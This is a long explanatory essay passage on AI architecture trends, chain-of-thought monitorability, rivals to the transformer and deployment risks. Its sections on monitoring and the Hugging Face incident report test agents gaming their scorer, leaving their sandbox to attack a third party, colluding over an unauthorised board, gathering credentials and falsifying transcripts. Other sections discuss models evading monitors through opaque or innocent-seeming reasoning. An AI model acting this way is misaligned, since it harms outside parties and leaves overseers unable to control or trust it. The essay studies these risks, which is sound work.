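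He gives several reasons why this is becoming less effective, and recurrent depth is not among them. Models now reason in the middle of conversations with people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so the boundary around the private reasoning is blurring. Models are also getting better at thinking about and shaping their own reasoning, and better training on text makes them more capable before they write anything.

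OpenAI's later research gives architecture a larger role. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), co-authored by Pachocki, used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing, and how far it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and so do models with "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase control. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

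This is compatible with what Pachocki said in September if better training would have caused trouble by itself. But it also means that a developer who wants readable reasoning can't ignore the architecture. The critics can't blame everything on recurrence either, because even if a developer gave it up, its models would still do more reasoning without writing it down as training improved.

### The dismissals and the search for a commitment

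Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had signed the monitorability paper, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

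Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denied this. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he had been working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, and that the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

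In an open letter published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep frontier models monitorable, keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source for The Information's article.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not describe it. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

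Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI may have reasons it can't disclose about former employees, and a company that had punished critics would be unlikely to admit it. The two sides largely agreed on the substance. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but gave no figure for depth and no date. It said this just after parting with the employee who was negotiating with other companies about such commitments.

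OpenAI took a more concrete step on 16 November, signing agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months. It will test, among other things, the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developer. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

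thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was access like an employee's. The engagements are short, and the assessors can speak only to some of the staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers regard the plan as a retreat from Altman's promise. Even so, a test of whether dangerous reasoning is detectable bears more directly on safety than a depth figure would. If Apollo finds that it isn't, a low depth will be little comfort.

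### What favours loops and what preserves text

The main commercial advantage of looping is that it saves memory. According to Understanding AI, a network that runs 100 layers twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while the developer has to store the weights for only half as many. Looping doesn't save computation, because each loop has to do its own calculations.

Developers also have a reason to want models to write less. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, but every token costs money and makes the customer wait. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI also found that a fairly small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, which the company pays for on every query.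 Customers, who usually see only a summary of the reasoning, get little of the benefit.

Three things have kept models reasoning in text so far, and none of them is a safety rule. The first is that language models learn to reason largely from human writing, which contains many examples of people working through problems in words. There is no comparable collection of internal states to learn from. A model can pick up "wait, that can't be right" from a textbook or a forum, but it would have to learn the equivalent in neuralese from scratch.

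Long latent chains are also hard to train. When a model learns from existing text, every token in a passage is available from the start, so the computer can process them all at once. If each step depends on an internal state from the step before, the steps must run one after another. Training corrections must also travel back through the whole chain, though Geiping and colleagues cut theirs off after eight rounds. Reinforcement learning is also difficult because it adjusts the probabilities of tokens, and an internal state is a list of numbers with no such probability unless the designers add randomness. Looped networks avoid most of this because they return to text after a few rounds. That may be why a developer tried looping in a flagship model before trying anything like Coconut.

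Finally, computing used for loops can't be used for more written steps. Suppose a customer will pay for one million runs through a layer. A 100-layer network can use them to write 10,000 tokens. If every layer runs twice per token, it can write only 5,000, and if every layer runs 1,000 times, only ten. This tradeoff explains why nobody loops a model a million times. The best balance is presumably where one more loop improves the answer as much as the tokens it displaces. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found this point at between two and four loops, but the design is secret, so this is a guess.

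These restraints are economic and technical, so research could remove them. Better methods for training on internal states would weaken the second, and cheaper computing might change the trade-off in the third. Safety research could also work in the opposite direction, by making written reasoning more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors in different ways. A developer could add such a stage to a looped model to make its written reasoning more informative, but this would not reduce the number of steps the network can take without writing anything down.

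The best-known forecast on this subject is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In the story, a leading company adopts "neuralese recurrence" in March 2027. Its models then pass thoughts to themselves as long lists of numbers, and their overseers can no longer read those thoughts. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, some readers accused Kokotajlo and his co-authors of misleading people with a hypothetical technology. The blog's author helped write the scenario, so he has an interest in how the forecast turns out.

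By September 2026, about six months earlier than in the scenario, a leading developer had reportedly put recurrence into its flagship model and had admitted that the model was harder to monitor. The scenario was also right that the motive would be performance and cost. But the recurrence it describes goes much further and replaces much of the written reasoning. Astra, on Pachocki's account, still has to write a token after at most twice as many steps as GPT-4. Feeding back just two internal states before each token would triple the hidden depth of a network without loops, which is more than the increase OpenAI acknowledges.

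## Cost, hardware and the rivals to the transformer

Recurrent depth changes how a transformer uses its layers, but the network is still a transformer. Other researchers want to replace the transformer, because it is expensive to run on long texts or because they doubt that a system trained mainly on text can become generally intelligent. Their designs have to compete with one that has had years of investment in chips and software, and a design that is cheaper or has an early lead can stay ahead of a better one.

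### How an early lead can decide the winner

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets with increasing returns, where each technology improves as more people adopt it. He had introduced the idea in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), using the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. Nobody could predict the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it may not be the better one.

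In Arthur's model, adopters choose one at a time, in random order, between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A. For them, A is worth a + rm and B is worth b + rn, where m and n are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, r is the gain from each earlier adopter, and a is larger than b. They choose B instead once its lead, n − m, exceeds (a − b)/r. The other half prefer B and follow the same rule in reverse.

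Suppose AI laboratories choose in turn between two kinds of network, A and B. For half of them, A is worth 10 + m and B is worth 7.5 + n, where m and n are the numbers of laboratories that have already chosen A and B. For the other half, the 10 and 7.5 are swapped. Each laboratory picks its favourite until one network leads by three. After that, every laboratory picks the leader, because it is worth more even to those that would have preferred the other. Reaching that lead takes nine choices on average, but only three if the first three laboratories all prefer A, which has a one in eight chance.

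Later efforts to help the losing architecture may achieve nothing. If A leads by 20 and a subsidy makes B worth 5 more, even the laboratories that like B best will still value it 12.5 less than A.

The winner can also be much worse than the loser would have been. Suppose all laboratories agree that A starts at 10 and gains 1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first laboratory chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adoptions A is worth 110, whereas B would have been worth 304 if the same laboratories had chosen it. This happens even though each laboratory chose the network that was more valuable at the time.

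In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. A large AI company has more freedom, because it can fund a technology that starts slowly until it catches up. Returns can also diminish with adoption, as when a popular technology makes its own inputs scarce. The legal site FindLaw's entry on path dependence uses "lock-in" only for cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch without high costs. By that standard, nobody has shown that AI is locked in to the transformer, because no rival has proved better at the largest scale.

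### Chips, software and skills

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes the same thing happening in AI research. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the computers and software of the day, whether or not it is better than other ideas. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Graphics chips, developed for video games, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

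Sasha Rush, a computer scientist then at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, pointed out in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that the transformer's inventors had chosen their form of attention because it was the most efficient to run. He thought it would be a "real coincidence" if the network that runs fastest on current hardware were also the most intelligent. He added that the transformer's advantage grows because developers use transformers that work, chip makers then build for them, and alternatives become harder to explore.

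According to Hooker, developing a new chip in 2020 took two to three years and cost $30–80 million, which was worthwhile only if the chip would be used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for networks already in commercial use. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication.

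Software and skills add to the transformer's lead. Rush concluded in 2022 that almost nothing important about the transformer's core had changed in five years, so engineers' experience kept its value. People have to write and debug fast code for a new network before anyone can test it fairly. The network may also require new serving software, which runs a model for many customers at once. Codex's reuse of earlier computation, for example, would have to work differently in a network with another kind of memory. Developers of the largest models must also reserve computing power years ahead, which Rush expected to discourage risky changes.

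Much of this advantage comes from matrix multiplication, though, rather than attention in particular, so a rival that uses the same operations can run on the same chips. Hooker also expected chip makers to accommodate popular variations on existing networks. Developers will therefore probably adopt a rival faster if they can fit it into a transformer than if they have to replace everything around it.

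### Rivals inside the network

Part of each transformer layer processes each token separately. A sparse mixture of experts gives this part many sets of weights, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores the experts for each token x, and the layer uses only the highest-scoring few. The output is Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is a chosen expert's output and gᵢ(x) is its weight in the sum. This saves computation but not memory, since any expert might be needed for the next token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token.

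The transformer has already incorporated one rival, mixture-of-experts. The newsletter post *At the base, the architecture wars are over* reports that the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 converged on mixture-of-experts transformers, and that the closed ones are widely believed to follow the same broad design.

State-space models and linear attention are designed to reduce the computation and memory that attention requires. Because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model must also keep a record of every token. The blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts this record at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights and a context of a million tokens. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts to reduce these requirements.

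A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size. In the simplest form, it updates the summary with hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and computes its output with yₜ = Chₜ, where hₜ is the summary, xₜ is the numbers representing the current token, and A, B and C are learned matrices. Linear attention works in a similar way. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and memory does not grow. But a fixed-size summary has to leave things out, which matters if an agent needs the exact wording of a line it read 500,000 tokens ago.

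Hybrids keep a few layers of full attention for such cases. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released in October 2025, has one full-attention layer for every three layers of linear attention. Moonshot reported that it beat a full-attention version with the same training, reduced the stored record by up to 75%, and produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. A 75% cut would shrink the 320-gigabyte record to 80 gigabytes. Transformers have meanwhile become cheaper to run. According to *The Post-Transformer Era*, DeepSeek 3.2 learns which earlier tokens it can ignore. Both developments favour mixing full attention with layers that cost less to run over abandoning attention.

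Text diffusion, the method behind DiffusionGemma, changes the order in which a model writes. The model typically starts with a passage of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable words and repeats the process. It might produce 1,000 tokens in 50 passes, while an ordinary model needs 1,000 passes. But each pass processes the whole text, so the total computation can be greater. The method is therefore better suited to giving one customer a fast answer than to serving thousands of customers on chips that are already busy.

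Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model from May 2025, generated 1,479 tokens a second. It roughly matched Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on programming tests, but scored 40.4% on difficult science questions, compared with Flash-Lite's 56.5%. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could hinder text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. That danger seems limited, because most text diffusion models use a transformer to make their predictions. If diffusion becomes dominant, it will probably change how transformers generate text without replacing the transformer itself.

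### Rivals that learn differently

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI should learn how the world works by predicting what will happen. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. His joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead converts what it observes into a list of numbers s, and a predictor P estimates the next list from the current one and an action a. Training reduces the error ‖P(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖², with safeguards to stop the network from making every list the same. To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal, also represented as a list of numbers.

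Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot data. Given pictures of the goal, robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects with a success rate of 65% to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but these tasks are far simpler than the long jobs that language agents already do on computers. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so LeCun's proposal would replace text prediction as the main way of learning, but not necessarily the transformer.

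Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wants systems to learn continually from their own experience. He and David Silver argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that there is a limit to how capable AI can become by imitating people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the most powerful AI to learn as he thinks the brain does, by adjusting its knowledge and preferences throughout its life in response to built-in rewards.

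One standard way to do this starts by computing the surprise, δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s), where v(s) is the value the system expected from its situation, r is the reward it received, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If an action turns out better than expected, δ is positive, and the system raises both its estimate v(s) and its tendency to repeat the action. A language agent, by contrast, can learn on the job only by adding text to its context or files.

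There is still little evidence that such learning can compete with language models. Dreamer, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in April 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, partly by practising in its own model of the game. Learning one game over a long period of training is still some way from learning a new office job. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes a language model with long-term memory that researchers had tested at only about 1.3 billion parameters, and notes that the problem of deciding what to remember is still unsolved.

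Continual learning also fits badly with how companies sell AI. Today millions of customers can share one set of weights, but if each customer's copy changed, the company would have to store them all. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up a terabyte per customer, though storing only small changes to shared weights would take much less space. Neural networks also often lose older skills when they learn something new, as Hooker notes.

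These costs might matter less if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would need very little computing power. A small group could then develop one without the giant data centres that favour the transformer. The brain runs on about as much power as an electric shaver, which Hooker also cites as a reason to doubt that current networks are the only way forward. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but this doesn't mean anyone is close to reproducing it.

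### What a very low cost per task means

The start-up Pathway claims to have a cheaper alternative. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a model with 150 million parameters that updates an internal memory as it reads examples, then reasons by repeated computation without writing out its steps. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. With two attempts at each puzzle, the model scored 29.5% at $0.0007 a task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 98% on the same puzzles at $0.52 a task, about 740 times as much. Per correct answer, Gemini costs about 220 times as much.

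The two scores come from different sets of puzzles. Pathway used the public set, which anyone can download and study. ARC Prize reports its leaderboard scores on a semi-private set, which it does not publish.

The costs are not comparable either. Pathway (2026) calculated its own cost from hardware time and says that the leaderboard's figures may reflect the prices developers charge. At $3 an hour for a chip, which is the paper's rate according to a comment on the Hugging Face page for *BDH-CQ*, $0.0007 buys about 0.84 seconds. A customer's price also has to cover staff, idle chips and profit. Pathway at first claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% on its low setting, cost 57 times as much as BDH-CQ. Pathway changed this to 11 times after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, although neither model had changed.

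| System | Score | Puzzles | Cost per task | Basis of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | Public | $0.0007 | Hardware time |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 34.2% | Semi-private | about $0.008 | Leaderboard |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Semi-private | $0.52 | Leaderboard |
| Plain transformer, 28 million parameters | 27.5% | Public | about $0.005 | Total budget, including training |

The last row comes from a blog post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, whose author trained an ordinary small transformer for about $2 in total, or half a cent for each of the 400 public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) similarly reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters. Much of BDH-CQ's low cost may therefore come from its being a small model that Pathway trained on similar data to solve one kind of puzzle. Gemini can also write code and answer legal questions.

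Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, and the NYU researcher Richard Zhong reproduced the score, though Pathway lists Kaiser among its investors and advisers. The unsigned comment on the page for *BDH-CQ* criticises Pathway for not testing a transformer of the same size with the same data, and for keeping important details of the design secret. It also notes that in the paper's own experiments, the model solved none of 72 puzzles that combined a colour swap with another rule.

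A small specialised model could still save a buyer money. Suppose the buyer runs it on every puzzle first and passes its failures to Gemini. If the scores carried over to the same puzzles and a perfect check caught every failure, the average cost per puzzle would be $0.0007 + 0.705 × $0.52, or about $0.37, a saving of 29%. Making the small model free would hardly increase the saving, because Gemini would still have to run on about 70% of the puzzles. For general use, a rival has to become much more capable before lowering its cost helps.

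### The wager on the transformer

Rush has a public bet on the question with Jonathan Frankle, now chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state-of-the-art position in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". Rush took the other side because he hoped that a small research group could come up with something radically new. By October 2022 he already expected to lose.

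The abstract of the MLSys talk *Do we need Attention?* calls the wager "off-hand", and the wager's terms are loose. "Transformer-like" could cover most of the rivals above. According to a commenter on *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money prediction market on the bet, Rush said that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another commenter asked about hybrids and got no ruling. When the podcast's host asked Rush about diffusion, he said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

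Manifold traders gave Frankle a 64% chance of winning on 19 April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. In 2025, 16 forecasters on a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), put the probability at 90%. Both groups are small, and Manifold's lower figure may partly reflect doubt about how the two men will interpret the terms. Frankle is very likely to win, since the leading language models still appear to be transformers or close relatives. His win would be weak evidence that the transformer is the best possible network. One Manifold trader who had bet against the transformer sold out because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new networks and work on reinforcement learning instead.

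### Which replacements would end language agents

A language agent needs a model that works in text, but not necessarily a transformer. Language agents could still be built on mixtures of experts or hybrids, since people would still give the agents written goals and the agents could still store written plans. A hybrid might even help, because a harness could keep more of a long job's record in the context before condensing it. Text diffusion would also keep the written goal and plan, although an overseer might find the drafts harder to follow.

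Pathway plans to build a language model that reasons the same way as BDH-CQ. Customers could still instruct an agent built on it in English, and the agent would be as easy to use as today's. But the agent's plan might exist only in the model's internal state, and its owner would lose much of the readable reasoning that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on.

The effect of a world model depends on what sets its goals. A language agent could tell a robot to clear the table and leave a JEPA-style model to work out the movements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested a similar combination of a language planner and narrow skills. If the world model did all the planning, the system would pursue a list of numbers representing a desired state, even if someone had first described that state in words.

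Continual learning could replace language agents with other kinds of agents even if developers kept using the transformer. An agent that learned mainly by changing its weights might still speak fluent English, but its memories, and eventually its goals, might be stored in those weights instead of in files people can read. Developers could limit this by storing skills and facts in the weights and keeping goals in text, but the rewards used to teach the skills would also shape what the agent tried to do.

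The investment in transformer hardware only partly protects language agents from competitors. It discourages networks that need unusual chips, but V-JEPA 2 runs on the same kind of hardware as a chatbot, and so could a transformer that kept learning. Language agents benefit more from the huge supply of human writing to learn from and from customers who already give their instructions in words.

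## Which risks each deployment pattern makes more likely

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a numerical estimate of one risk, that people lose control of an AI system. A design that lowers this risk can raise others. For example, an agent that follows its written instructions closely is less likely to turn against its owner but more useful to an owner who wants to do harm. The pressures on developers and buyers could lead to at least six patterns of deployment, several of which already coexist.

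### A few powerful agents, with readable or opaque reasoning

The most capable language agents are less likely to succeed at long, secret schemes if a handful of companies run them and they have to write down most of their reasoning, because each written step gives a monitor another chance to notice the scheme. If the monitor recognises each step as suspicious with probability d, and its mistakes are independent, it misses all n steps of a plan with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Even a poor monitor with d = 0.05 would miss a plan with 100 written steps only 0.6% of the time.

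If the same agents did most of this work silently and wrote down only ten steps, the monitor would miss the plan 60% of the time. Their schemes would succeed more often, though the agents would be no more inclined to scheme. The formula overestimates detection in both cases because a monitor's mistakes are rarely independent. A model that has learned to describe forbidden actions in innocent terms may get every step past the monitor. A model's greater control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, can therefore weaken monitoring as much as hidden steps do.

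Opaque reasoning also makes it harder to learn from failures. An agent that deletes a customer's files may have misunderstood the request, exploited a flaw in a test or tried to hide an earlier mistake, and each cause needs a different remedy. METR wants companies to log such incidents and look into the "motives" behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without any reasoning to read, investigators would mostly have to guess. But opacity may slow the spread of dangerous abilities to cheap copies, because rivals can't train their models on reasoning that was never written down.

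When agents are readable and obedient, the people in charge become the larger worry. A government or company that wants to do something illegal usually needs employees to carry it out, and some of them refuse or tell a journalist. Obedient agents would remove this obstacle, and their readable reasoning would help whoever gives the orders confirm that they are obeying.

Written reasoning is still useful as long as developers' own monitors catch most attempts at harmful actions before any harm occurs. An early sign that it has become less useful is that outsiders find incidents first, or that reviewers see nothing wrong in the reasoning that led to a harmful action. An even earlier sign is growth in what models can do without written reasoning, which the UK's AI Security Institute has measured for Astra.

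### Large numbers of interacting agents

When many agents interact, failures can occur even if none of the agents is misaligned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from them. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, as when two delivery robots each wait for the other to go through a door. Agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that fairly simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high in a simulated market without communicating.

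Two agents that serve their owners faithfully will still clash if their owners' interests conflict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety claims do not cover this risk because they concern how well a single agent follows its instructions.

Connections between agents can also turn small errors into large ones. Suppose each agent that makes an error leads R others, on average, to make one too. As long as R is below 1, one initial error produces 1/(1 − R) errors in total, which is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R reaches 1, errors can keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect. A network can therefore work well for years and then fail badly after its agents start to rely on each other slightly more. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn about minor changes in how agents are connected.

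Widespread use of one model adds the danger that many companies will have the same flaw at once. If 1,000 companies run unrelated agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, about ten of the agents will be flawed on average. If they all run the same model, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are more concerned about what a group of agents might achieve together. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a network that can do any task people routinely do, though no single agent in it can do them all. For example, a coordinator might divide a financial report among several specialist agents and combine their results. A better coordinator could suddenly make the network more capable, and developers might not notice because they mostly test agents one at a time.

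Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks. They argue that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so buyers will choose cheaper specialists, which common standards will make easy to connect. The evidence is mixed. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used large closed models and considered the running costs negligible. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents help less as the single agent improves. Both findings suggest that many copies of a few general models are more likely than a patchwork of specialists.

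Copies of one model may also find it easier to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage because it reduces misalignment within the group. But easier cooperation also weakens the main safety benefit of having many agents, which is that no single system can easily take control when others with different designs and owners can expose or resist it.

The available controls depend on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. On shared platforms and the open internet, interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation can correct. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping markets for agents separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure,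 and having people check outputs before they take effect. Without such a plan, they expect agents to join the existing human economy.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for two early signs of a patchwork AGI: groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Both appeared on a small scale in July 2026.

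### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and at least some of these were impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an unauthorised board. Of the exercises they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

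Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, with access to OpenAI's records. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal of information important to their conclusions.

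The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any exercise, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The group was fairly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. A few left, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

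The incident is good evidence for the dangers of interacting agents. Isolated agents with separate tasks formed a group that did things none of them could have done alone. This is collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it, because OpenAI did not want these agents to cooperate at all. It also happened in the setting that should be easiest to control, where one organisation governs every agent. The incident gives less support to the case for a patchwork AGI, since most of the activity came from copies of one internal model.

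The incident also supports the concern that training can override written goals. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced probing the environment for ways to cheat. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials that might help the group. This is a small example of the power-seeking that worries Carlsmith, in which a system gains power as a means to another end. But the agents were not trying to take power from people, and Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

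Readable reasoning did nothing to prevent the attack, because OpenAI was not monitoring it during these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But by then it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring available in July may have been less effective. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

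The reasoning was much more useful afterwards, when the investigators learned why agents had joined from about 1,300 transcripts that included it. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal answers. A company that believed this might have hidden its answers better without making the agents any less determined to deceive the scorer.

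The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases found were small and easy to notice. Future investigators may not be able to trust a record that agents can alter.

If the agents' reasoning had been opaque, the investigators would still have had their messages, since agents need to share information to cooperate. But the messages might not have shown why each agent took part. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents might hide messages in ordinary text or gradually come to communicate in ways people can't understand.

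### Narrow services under human direction

Drexler's services, which each do a limited task for a person, make this kind of incident less likely. Forming alliances or collecting credentials would do little to help a service that stops after translating a contract. Such a service can still be dangerous if a person supplies the long-term plan. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and the people behind it planned the attack.

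*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that requires neither a misaligned agent nor a malicious person. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI services can do more of this work at lower cost, each organisation has a good reason to use them, and people gradually lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. A government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages has to worry about a general strike, but if that share fell to 5%, it could ignore one, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens.

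This can happen even if humans direct each service. A manager who automates a claims department is acting in the company's interest, and a competitor would do the same, but nobody decides how much work the economy as a whole should hand over. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning the companies, voting, and using AI advice might not be enough for people to protect themselves, because the parts of society affect one another. For example, wealth from an automated economy can buy political influence, and automated media can shape what voters want.

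The argument shows how people could lose control without a takeover, but it is little help in predicting how fast. The process has not gone far in American firms. According to the Census working paper, two-thirds of those that use AI use it only to help people with tasks. An early sign would be a lasting fall in workers' share of national income. Another would be reviewers who almost never change a decision. If they overturned 5% of an AI service's decisions one year and 0.1% a few years later, the service might have improved or the reviewers might have stopped checking. An organisation could find out which by planting a few errors and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

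### Cheap open-weight agents

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall it or see what people do with it. This makes misuse more likely. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) argues that the danger grows as language agents get better at pursuing the goals they are given, which is supposed to make them safe. If an agent reliably pursues any goal that its owner types in English, a terrorist group can use it without expert programmers. Readable plans would also help such a group, because members who feared an accident with their own biological weapon could check what the agent planned to do.

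Yum gives several reasons to think the harm would outweigh the benefits. Some harms, such as extinction, are irreversible, and no benefit is permanent in the same way. Criminals can also move faster because malicious software, unlike a medical system, doesn't have to pass tests and gain approval. Causing damage is also generally easier than keeping something beneficial working. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A ban would have been extremely hard to enforce.

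Yum doubts that developers could restrict language agents to responsible people, since hackers steal software and some users only pretend to be responsible. He also expects determined users to get around built-in refusals. Both doubts are strongest for open-weight agents, which people can get without stealing them. A company that keeps its weights private can at least watch for misuse and close accounts.

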